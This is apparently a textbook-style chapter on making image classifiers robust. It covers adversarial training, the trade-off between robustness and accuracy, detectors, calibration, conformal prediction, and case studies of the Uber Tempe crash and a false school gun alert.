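Certified training provides provable guarantees of robustness but greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Developers who do not need a guarantee usually choose adversarial training, which alters training images to fool the network and teaches it to label them correctly. This is the main remedy for small deliberate changes, but it does little to prevent errors caused by tilted cameras or snow, which require other kinds of training data or a different network design.

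### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has done as much harm as the budget allows:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ a change within the budget. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. The training program approximates the maximum with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a common version in which one training step goes as follows:

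1. Take a batch of one or two thousand images and add a small random change to each.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image. Every step moves each colour value by up to 2/255, and the total change stays within 8/255.
3. Compute a loss with two parts. One penalises wrong labels on the original images, and the other penalises any difference between the network's confidences for an original and for its attacked copy.
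4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower this loss, then start again with the next batch. The old attacked images are no longer the most harmful ones, because the weights have changed.

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as running the network three times, with one run to get the scores and the equivalent of two more to compute the gradient for the weights. In an adversarial training step, each of the ten attack steps takes two runs, the attack needs one more run on the original inputs, and the final loss and weight update take six. The total is 27 runs, nine times as many as in an ordinary step.

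### How far larger networks and more data can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 71%. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million pictures from image generators. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, but E remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two generators that the researchers left out of the fit.

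It also showed that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computation, robust accuracy reached 73.71% under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and clean accuracy reached 93.68%.

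The formula predicts that further scaling will bring slow gains and then a plateau near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic data. Matching the measured human accuracy, also about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. The researchers' best network used a little over 10^21. This estimate extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten from a single family of networks, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. But even if it is a thousand times too high, nobody is likely to use that much computation to classify small images into ten classes.

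To explain the plateau, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The people's accuracy averaged 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid because they no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label. In the others, no object was clearly visible.

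Assuming people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set was 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study had only three human participants, all authors or their colleagues, and the attack targeted the network rather than people. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore make 100% accuracy an unrealistic expectation, but they don't explain most of the network's failures. Developers who plan to report robust accuracy should first have people label a sample of the attacked images, especially if the images are small.

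### Progress since 2024

RobustBench still ranks the network with 73.71% robust accuracy first on CIFAR-10. Another entry, the same network with the MeanSparse operation added, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. An attack tailored to MeanSparse lowered that entry's robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network, as had also happened on CIFAR-100.

Recent methods tend to bring small gains. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module that rescales a network's internal values. It raised a small CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28% and lowered its clean accuracy from 85.04% to 84.37%. The gain was 9.5 points under twenty steps of projected gradient descent, a weaker test, so about two thirds of it disappeared under AutoAttack, and a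 tailored attack might remove more. RobustBench lists a similar small network at 58.50% after training on 100 million extra generated images, so data made far more difference than the module.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at how many pictures a network accepts as, say, a cat. They altered random noise until the network was more than 90% confident in the label, repeated this many times, and measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. If the pictures a network accepts as cats fill nearly the whole space of images, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

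Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower-dimensional classes, but even the most robust networks confidently labelled vastly more pictures than people would. The method may exaggerate this gap because each search starts from fresh noise and stops once confidence is high enough, leaving much of the noise in the picture. The result still suggests that errors near ordinary images and confident labels for nonsense are partly the same problem, and that training on images within 8/255 of photographs addresses only a small part of it.

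### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. *VanillaBench* supplies the comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The gaps in the table are averages in percentage points:

| Images | Largest change | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to ordinary network of same or similar design |
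|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column better measures how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. It is only approximate, since about half of the matches use a related design rather than the same one, and the ordinary scores come from different publications. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 13.96 points. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides a cleaner comparison on ImageNet, because the same researchers trained the same three designs both ways. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies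 of 80% to 83%, and adversarial training lowered them by about ten points.

The newest networks do better than the averages. The MeanSparse network has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary one. On 10,000 ordinary test images, it would make about 640 errors instead of 50. The extra errors may also fall unevenly. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes studies in which adversarial training widened the differences in accuracy between classes or groups. A developer should therefore compare the two networks label by label.

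### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 times the label.

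Averaging the weak features cancels most of the randomness, so the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who is allowed to change each feature by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

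No other way of combining the features avoids the conflict. Suppose a classifier is right on 99 of every 100 inputs. The strong feature indicates the wrong class in five of the 100, so the classifier must get at least four of those five right by following the weak features instead. If the attacker reverses the weak features of the other 95, each looks exactly like an input from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four times out of five. It gets at most a fifth of the 95 right, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

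*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) and related papers extend the argument, described earlier for random numbers, that most inputs with many dimensions lie near an error even if errors are rare.

But photographs need not resemble either construction. The dimension argument assumes that each class spreads smoothly over the space of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class packs much of its probability into a small volume, and the 10 to 20 directions that Salvatore and colleagues measured suggest that real classes do. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates the effect from real image collections and concludes that it can't be the only reason for current failures. However, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that packing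 is not enough for robustness, because two tightly packed classes could still lie right next to each other.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images with different labels are. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness steps (0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1) in some colour value, while the usual limit on adversarial changes is 8 steps. In a collection of house-number images, the smallest gap was 24 steps after the researchers set aside three duplicate or very noisy images. They proved that, given such gaps, a classifier that labels each image by its nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust. If the classes are 54 steps apart, an image changed by up to 27 steps is still at least as close to its own class as to any other.

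This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because "nearest class" means nearest to any possible picture of a cat or a dog, and nobody has a complete set of those pictures. Distances between existing photographs also don't show whether an image in between would look like another class. Some of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked came to show a different object within 8 steps, so part of the conflict seems real at that limit. But the 727 invalid images out of 10,000 are too few to account for a robust accuracy of 74%.

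Much of the remaining gap seems to exist because it is hard to learn robust rules that carry over to new images. Yang and colleagues found that robustly trained networks did far better on their training images than on test images, and that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the difference. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to poor generalisation and stresses the amount of training data. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) raises the less hopeful possibility that a robust classifier exists but takes too much computation to find.

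The trade-off also disappears in some settings. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, particularly on MNIST, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, apparently because the attacked copies served as extra data. In *RobustART* (2021), adversarial training with a tiny budget of 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. The loss of accuracy is therefore worth measuring for each project, and a developer with little data may see none.

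### Protection against one kind of change

Training a network to resist one kind of image change may not protect it against others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against pixel changes of up to 4/255, and its accuracy under attack by such changes was 71.0%. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between such a change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%. A network trained only against rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy against the pixel changes.

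The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed helps to explain this. If its features are laid out as a picture, the strong feature is one particular pixel. A classifier that relies on that pixel withstands small changes to every pixel, but it can fail when a shift moves the strong pixel elsewhere. A classifier that averages all the weak features isn't affected by their positions, but small changes reverse them. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a version of this task, no classifier's average accuracy over the two attacks can be much better than guessing.

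The trade-off is smaller on real images. The researchers attacked each training image both by rotating it and by changing its pixels, then trained on whichever version had the higher loss. Accuracy against an attacker who could choose either change rose from 8.7% to 65.7%. One classifier can therefore keep most of the protection against both changes, though it loses a few points of accuracy and each kind of change requires extra computation. But accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker mixed the two, for instance by using half the rotation and half the pixel budget, because training on each change separately had not fully covered their combinations.

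Training on several types of change can also produce misleading results. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on gradient-based attacks under three norms at once. The network learned to mask its gradients under two of them, and attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Networks trained on a strong attack therefore still need to be tested with a different kind of attack. Partly for this reason, Talluri tests networks under three norms, even if they were trained under only one.

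The strength of the attack used in adversarial training matters as well as its kind. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports on text classifiers, including spam filters, that went through repeated rounds of adversarial training. The goal was to reduce the success rate of a strong gradient-guided attack to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. Larger spam classifiers reached this goal with less extra computation relative to their original training, which is more encouraging than the CIFAR-10 forecasts. But when the training used a weaker attack that tries random words or word fragments, no classifier of any size reached the goal.

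### More data, augmentation and symmetry

Extra data are the one remedy that has repeatedly raised clean and robust accuracy together. RobustBench has several entries with the same design, WideResNet-70-16, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

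The training methods also differed, so the data don't explain all of the improvement. But the third network beat the second with half as many images, which fits the finding of Bartoldson and colleagues that realistic pictures help more. Training on web-scale collections of photographs also works. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that adversarial training on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion images, beat earlier ImageNet records by 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points under three norms.

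Size also goes with fewer failures that nobody designed for a particular network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averaged failure rates over random changes, masks, pasted-in objects, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and artistic versions of objects. With x as the number of weights, it fitted the line

failure rate in % = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(x)

Networks with ten times as many weights had a failure rate about 13 points lower. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because extrapolating it gives a failure rate of zero at about 35 billion weights. The comparison also used existing networks, and the larger ones may have had other advantages. The cheapest way for a developer to apply this finding is to adapt a large network that somebody else has already trained to the task.

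Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as tilted, darkened or blurred ones. It takes much less computation than adversarial training because the alterations are random and need no search. But random copies seldom include the worst ones, which is why the worst-of-10 training of Engstrom and colleagues did so much better against rotations on ImageNet. Augmentation also works alongside adversarial training. On RobustBench, a 2022 WideResNet-34-10 entry built around a new augmentation strategy has a robust accuracy of 57.81% and a clean accuracy of 88.71%, compared with 53.08% and 84.92% for a well-known 2019 entry with the same architecture. Both were trained without extra images, though other improvements in those three years may have contributed. Too much augmentation can do harm. *RobustART* suggests that attacks on already heavily altered images may be too hard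 for a network to learn from.

A designer can also build a symmetry into the classifier instead of training it to learn the symmetry from examples. The simplest way is to run the network on four copies of each image, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and average the four sets of scores. Rotating the original image by 90 degrees only changes the order of the copies, so the average and the label stay exactly the same. This requires no additional training and works for every image, including those unlike the training data.

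The guarantee is narrow. After a turn of 10 degrees, the camera or software has to compute new pixel values, so the four versions are no longer the same and the label may change. Similarly, a classifier built to ignore cyclic shifts may still change its label when a real camera shifts. Building in a symmetry also makes labels consistent without ensuring that they are correct, and the wrong symmetry causes errors. For example, a classifier that ignores half turns can't tell a 6 from a 9. Rearranging pixels doesn't help with objects in unusual poses, but the high score of Gemini 1.5 Flash suggests that scale and varied data can produce the robustness to such poses that nobody has managed to build in.

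### Choosing a remedy

Whether adversarial training pays depends on how often attacks occur and what they cost. Take the 73.71% network and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and assume that every attack on the ordinary one succeeds:

| | Errors on unaltered images | Errors on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.5% | 100% |
| Robust network | 6.3% | 26.3% |

If all errors are equally bad, the robust network is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about one in 14 images. If an error caused by an attacker is a hundred times as bad as an ordinary one, that threshold falls to about one in 1,300. The threshold also depends heavily on which network the developer would otherwise use. If it is the standard network on RobustBench, which has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, the threshold is about one in 70 when all errors are equally bad.

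Nobody is attacking the shoe classifier on its conveyor belt, so adversarial training would only add errors. Its maker should photograph more boots at the bad angles and train the classifier on whichever of several rotations it classifies worst. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) supports a similar choice for robots. Ordinary training gave the best accuracy in its tests, although the gap was smaller for larger networks.

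Weather and dirt cause errors in a road-sign classifier far more often than attackers do. Its maker would do best to start from a large pretrained network and add photographs from more countries, seasons and cameras, then train on simulated stickers if vandalism is a concern. Pixel changes of 8/255 are a poor model of weather, dirt or stickers. People constantly try to get past a filter for forbidden images, and they can alter every pixel of what they upload. Adversarial training is therefore worthwhile for such a filter despite its drawbacks, provided that it covers crops, rotations and their combinations with small pixel changes, as well as the pixel changes alone.

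After retraining a classifier, the maker has to repeat every test, including those the old version passed. Training a classifier to handle one kind of change in its inputs can make it worse at handling another, as happened with rotated MNIST digits.

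## Catching and containing errors in operation

Even a retrained and retested classifier will make some errors in use. Its developer can still check its labels against other evidence, make it refuse doubtful inputs, and design the rest of the system so that a wrong label does little damage.

### Refusing to answer

The simplest safeguard is abstention, in which the classifier outputs a label only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Researchers call the share of inputs it answers its coverage. Suppose the maker of the sign reader tries several thresholds on 10,000 test photographs and gets these results:

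| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 310 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 50 | 0.54% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 8 | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 avoids 42 errors, but the classifier then refuses another 1,200 photographs, 1,158 of which it would have labelled correctly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a refusal. If confidence equals the chance of being right, the classifier should answer when

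(1 − confidence) × cost of an error < cost of a refusal

The threshold should be 0.99 if an error is 100 times as bad as a refusal, but 0.9 is enough if it is only ten times as bad.

### Calibration

This rule requires calibration, meaning that the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated classifier correctly labels 90% of the photographs to which it assigns confidence 0.9. To check calibration, a developer sorts test images into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the classifier's accuracy on that group.

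A common fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, T, before applying softmax. For the cat photograph in the first section, T = 2 lowers the confidence in the wrong label from 0.87 to 0.70 but leaves the label unchanged. The developer chooses the T that makes confidence best fit the correct labels on validation images.

Calibration alone doesn't make abstention useful. A classifier that is right on 90% of images and assigns every image a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Calibration can also hold on average but fail for a subgroup. If 5% of the photographs with confidence 0.95 show rain at night, the classifier could be right on 97% of the others and only 57% of the rainy ones, and its accuracy across all of them would still be 95%.

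Distribution shift causes a similar problem. The developer chose T to fit one mix of images, and when the mix changes, confidence may not fall as much as accuracy does. The Air Force's target-recognition program shows how large the gap can become. D'Amour and colleagues found with classifiers for eye disease that good calibration on familiar data doesn't identify which classifier will stay calibrated on new data. A threshold that lets through one error per thousand answers in clear weather may therefore let through many more in snow, and the developer won't know how many without labelling some snowy photographs.

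### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Networks can assign very high confidence to their predictions on inputs unlike their training data, so developers often add a separate detector for such inputs. Three common kinds of detector each compare a different quantity with a threshold.

A detector that rejects inputs with a low maximum softmax score works just like abstention, because that score is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. The detector can be weak, and would have accepted most of the images of house numbers that Hein and colleagues gave to a network trained on CIFAR-10.

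The energy score uses information that softmax discards. It is

energy = −log( exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … )

and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. For the cat's scores of 5.1, 3.2 and −1.7, the energy is −5.24. Subtracting 5 from every score gives 0.1, −1.8 and −6.7. The confidences don't change at all, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but the energy rises to −0.24. An energy detector can therefore flag an input for which every label has an unusually low score, even if one label is well ahead of the others.

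The third kind of detector measures distances between images using their features, the list of numbers that represents each image in the last layers of a network. It compares a new image's features with those of the training images and flags the new image if even its closest matches are far away.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these numbers measures whether an input is unfamiliar. Uncertainty-based methods treat doubt between labels as a sign of unfamiliarity, and feature-based methods treat distance from training examples the same way. But a classifier is rightly unsure whether a dirty speed limit sign shows 30 or 80, even though such signs are familiar. It may also be sure about a round advertisement with a large "50" on it, which is unfamiliar. The advertisement's features may lie close to those of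 real signs because the network learned only what distinguishes one speed limit from another. The paper finds that larger models, more data, combining the two kinds of method, and training on unfamiliar inputs do not remove this mismatch. Models that estimate how likely an image is, without using labels, also have limitations.

The criticism matters less to someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels, since refusing to label the dirty sign is sensible even though the sign is familiar. But the maker added the detector to catch inputs like the advertisement, and if the advertisement gets the same score as a real sign, no threshold can separate the two.

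### Whether detection can be learned

Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a good detector cannot always be learned, however much training data is available. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a necessary condition for learning such detectors and several theorems on when it is impossible. They use the standard theory of learning from examples, in which a method succeeds if, given enough data, its result gets close to the best one available.

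For example, suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the inputs in use will be unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar ones lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1. If they lie between 0.9 and 1, the best detector rejects that range, which catches all the unfamiliar inputs but also rejects a tenth of the familiar ones. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both cases, and a learning method can't determine from them which detector to produce, however much data it receives.

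Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their theorems may not hold in practice. For instance, photographs of teapots hardly overlap with photographs of road signs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic and say that detection works reasonably well in practice. They weaken the definition of learning so that the amount of data needed may differ from case to case, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all. Under this definition, several of the negative results become positive, and Garov and Chaudhuri supply learning methods for the cases where learning is possible. This is of limited help to a developer, who doesn't know in advance which case applies and so can't tell how many images would be enough.

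### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that looks good in tests can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are right. For half to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

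Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the sign reader ignores one video frame and waits for the next, a false alarm has almost no effect. But if a person spends 20 seconds on each alarm, reviewing 5,090 alarms takes about 28 hours.

A school in Pennsylvania recently had this problem with a weapons detector that analyses how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that it often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the detector was nowhere near that. Even 95% might not have been enough, because if it meant false alarms for 5% of people, a school with 1,500 pupils would get about 75 every morning. The manufacturer's chief executive said the school was a test site, not an operational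 deployment. The school still had its walk-through detector, so it could switch off the new one without losing its existing protection.

### Detectors of adversarial examples

Detection is harder when someone chooses inputs to evade it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers, which relied on supposed differences between adversarial examples and natural images. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which detector was in use. The researchers defeated all ten by designing a loss for each detector, so that the attack searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. They concluded that the supposed differences were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

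A certified detector avoids this contest for changes within a stated budget. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from the Lipschitz bound described earlier. Suppose the lead of any label can change by at most K for each unit of l-2 distance. Before an attack on a correctly labelled image, the wrong label is behind, so its lead is below 0. A change of size ε can raise that lead to at most

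K × ε

A detector that rejects every image whose top label leads by K × ε or less will therefore catch every successful attack of size ε or less, however the attacker found it. With K = 2 and ε = 0.1, it rejects any lead up to 0.2. It also rejects unaltered images with small leads. The detector accepts exactly those images for which the Lipschitz bound guarantees that no change of size ε or less can alter the label. On most standard networks, any provable K is huge, so it would reject nearly every image.

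The researchers' practical detectors replace K with an estimate for each image. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack tested, and a proof covered 62% to 82% of those attacks. The other rejections are supported only by experiments, so a new attack might evade the detectors. On a vision transformer for ImageNet with ε = 0.1, the method caught all the attacks and rejected 3.6% of clean images, while the strongest earlier detector in the comparison caught 89.5% of attacks and rejected 11.2% of clean images.

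But 0.1 is a very small budget. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, it lets an attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image by one brightness step each. With a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the network lowered that to 32.2%, which is still too high for most uses.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of choosing between one label and none, a classifier can output a set of labels that is likely to include the right one. Conformal prediction makes such sets with a guaranteed success rate. With 999 labelled images that played no part in training and a target of 90%, it works like this:

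1. For each of the 999 images, compute 1 minus the confidence in the correct label. A high result means the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the results and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new image, output every label whose confidence is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

A dirty sign might get the set "30 or 80", while a clear one gets just "30". At least 90% of sets are guaranteed to include the correct label, on average over future images. Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee, although "coverage" here doesn't mean how many inputs the classifier answers.

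If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999 images, its result is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 results are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the correct label is in the set. This proof doesn't require calibrated confidences or even a good classifier, though a bad classifier produces larger sets.

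The proof does require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely. A snowy image violates this condition if the other 999 are from summer. If one image in ten is now of a new kind for which the sets always miss the correct label, the success rate drops from 90% to 81%, and this may not be apparent from the sets themselves. The maker can restore the guarantee by repeating the procedure with labelled images from the new conditions. If some of the old images show snow, giving those more weight can also work, but the maker has to know how much more common snow has become. Neither correction works against an attacker who chooses the images, or for an advertisement, which has no correct label for a set to include.

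The guarantee is also easy to misread, because it covers all sets together, while the car may act on only some of them. Suppose the car acts only when a set contains a single label, and that of 1,000 sets, 500 contain a single label and 500 contain every label. The sets with every label always include the correct one, so all of the 100 permitted misses could fall among the single-label sets. The car would then be wrong on 20% of the signs it acts on, although the 90% guarantee holds. The maker should therefore measure the error rate among single-label sets separately.

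### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records what the car's software was doing:

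| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
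| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but never labelled her as a pedestrian. The wrong labels did so much harm because of how the rest of the software used them. Every time the label changed, the program treated the object as new and discarded its earlier positions, even though these showed something crossing the road whatever its label was. The program also assumed that objects labelled "other" were stationary, and that vehicles and bicycles would usually follow their lane.

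The car still had enough room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 50 metres from the point of impact. From 44 mph, the hardest braking the software permitted would have stopped it in roughly 40 metres, including the distance travelled while braking force built up.

The program recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, but hit her at 39 mph.

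Uber built its test car on a Volvo that had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but set these to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said that the radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the crash in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system works, but a British research group's closed-track test with a dummy also ended in either no impact or a much slower one. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

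This left the operator as the main safeguard. She was looking down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber could have foreseen that some operators would stop watching, and the NTSB criticised it for not guarding against this.

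### The false gun alert in Baltimore County

In the second case, the human reviewers were attentive and made the right decision, but armed police came anyway. Baltimore County's schools use software from the company Omnilert that searches camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, who was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School. The Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

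- At 7:04 p.m., the system issued an alert.
- By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

According to the students' lawsuit, described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the four boys and handcuffed and searched them. The officers had not seen the cancellation.

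The principal had not seen the cancellation either. According to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education, quoted in the Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge it. Zooming in on a phone in this way "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The school system says staff outside its safety office receive alerts only for awareness, but nothing stopped one of them from acting on an alert that the reviewers had already cancelled.

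Real threats were also rare among the alerts, according to the inspector general's figures. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on to the schools required a call to the police. Fewer than one flag in 2,500 therefore involved a threat that required police. Not all the other flags were errors, since some involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. But the lawsuit alleges that the software gave this image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. A single image can't show that the software was badly calibrated, but if scores like this were common among the alerts, they must have overstated the probability of a firearm.

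Omnilert's staff had also looked at the image and forwarded it. The inspector general attributed the flag to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Reviewers who see an ambiguous image with a high score may trust the score, and a company that sells gun detection has good reason to forward doubtful cases. It is therefore useful that the second reviewers worked for someone else.

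### Limiting the harm from remaining errors

Restricting a system's operating conditions can limit harm, but only if the system can tell when it has left them. For example, switching a sign reader off in fog requires a separate way to measure the fog. Uber's software could run only on routes the company had mapped, and the car checked its position continuously. The rule against driving in heavy rain or snow depended on the operators. Neither restriction helped with people who cross the road outside a crossing, because a car in a city can't avoid them by choosing its route.

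Additional sensors can catch errors that the classifier's confidence doesn't reveal, but their value depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that most of the misses happen in bad weather, which accounts for 2% of driving and in which each sensor misses 40% of obstacles. Each still misses 1% overall, but both miss the same obstacle about 32 times in 10,000. A second network that uses the same camera would usually be a worse check than the radar, since networks tend to make the same mistakes. A classifier that reads road signs could instead compare its readings with a map, which fog doesn't affect, although the map will be wrong at new roadworks.

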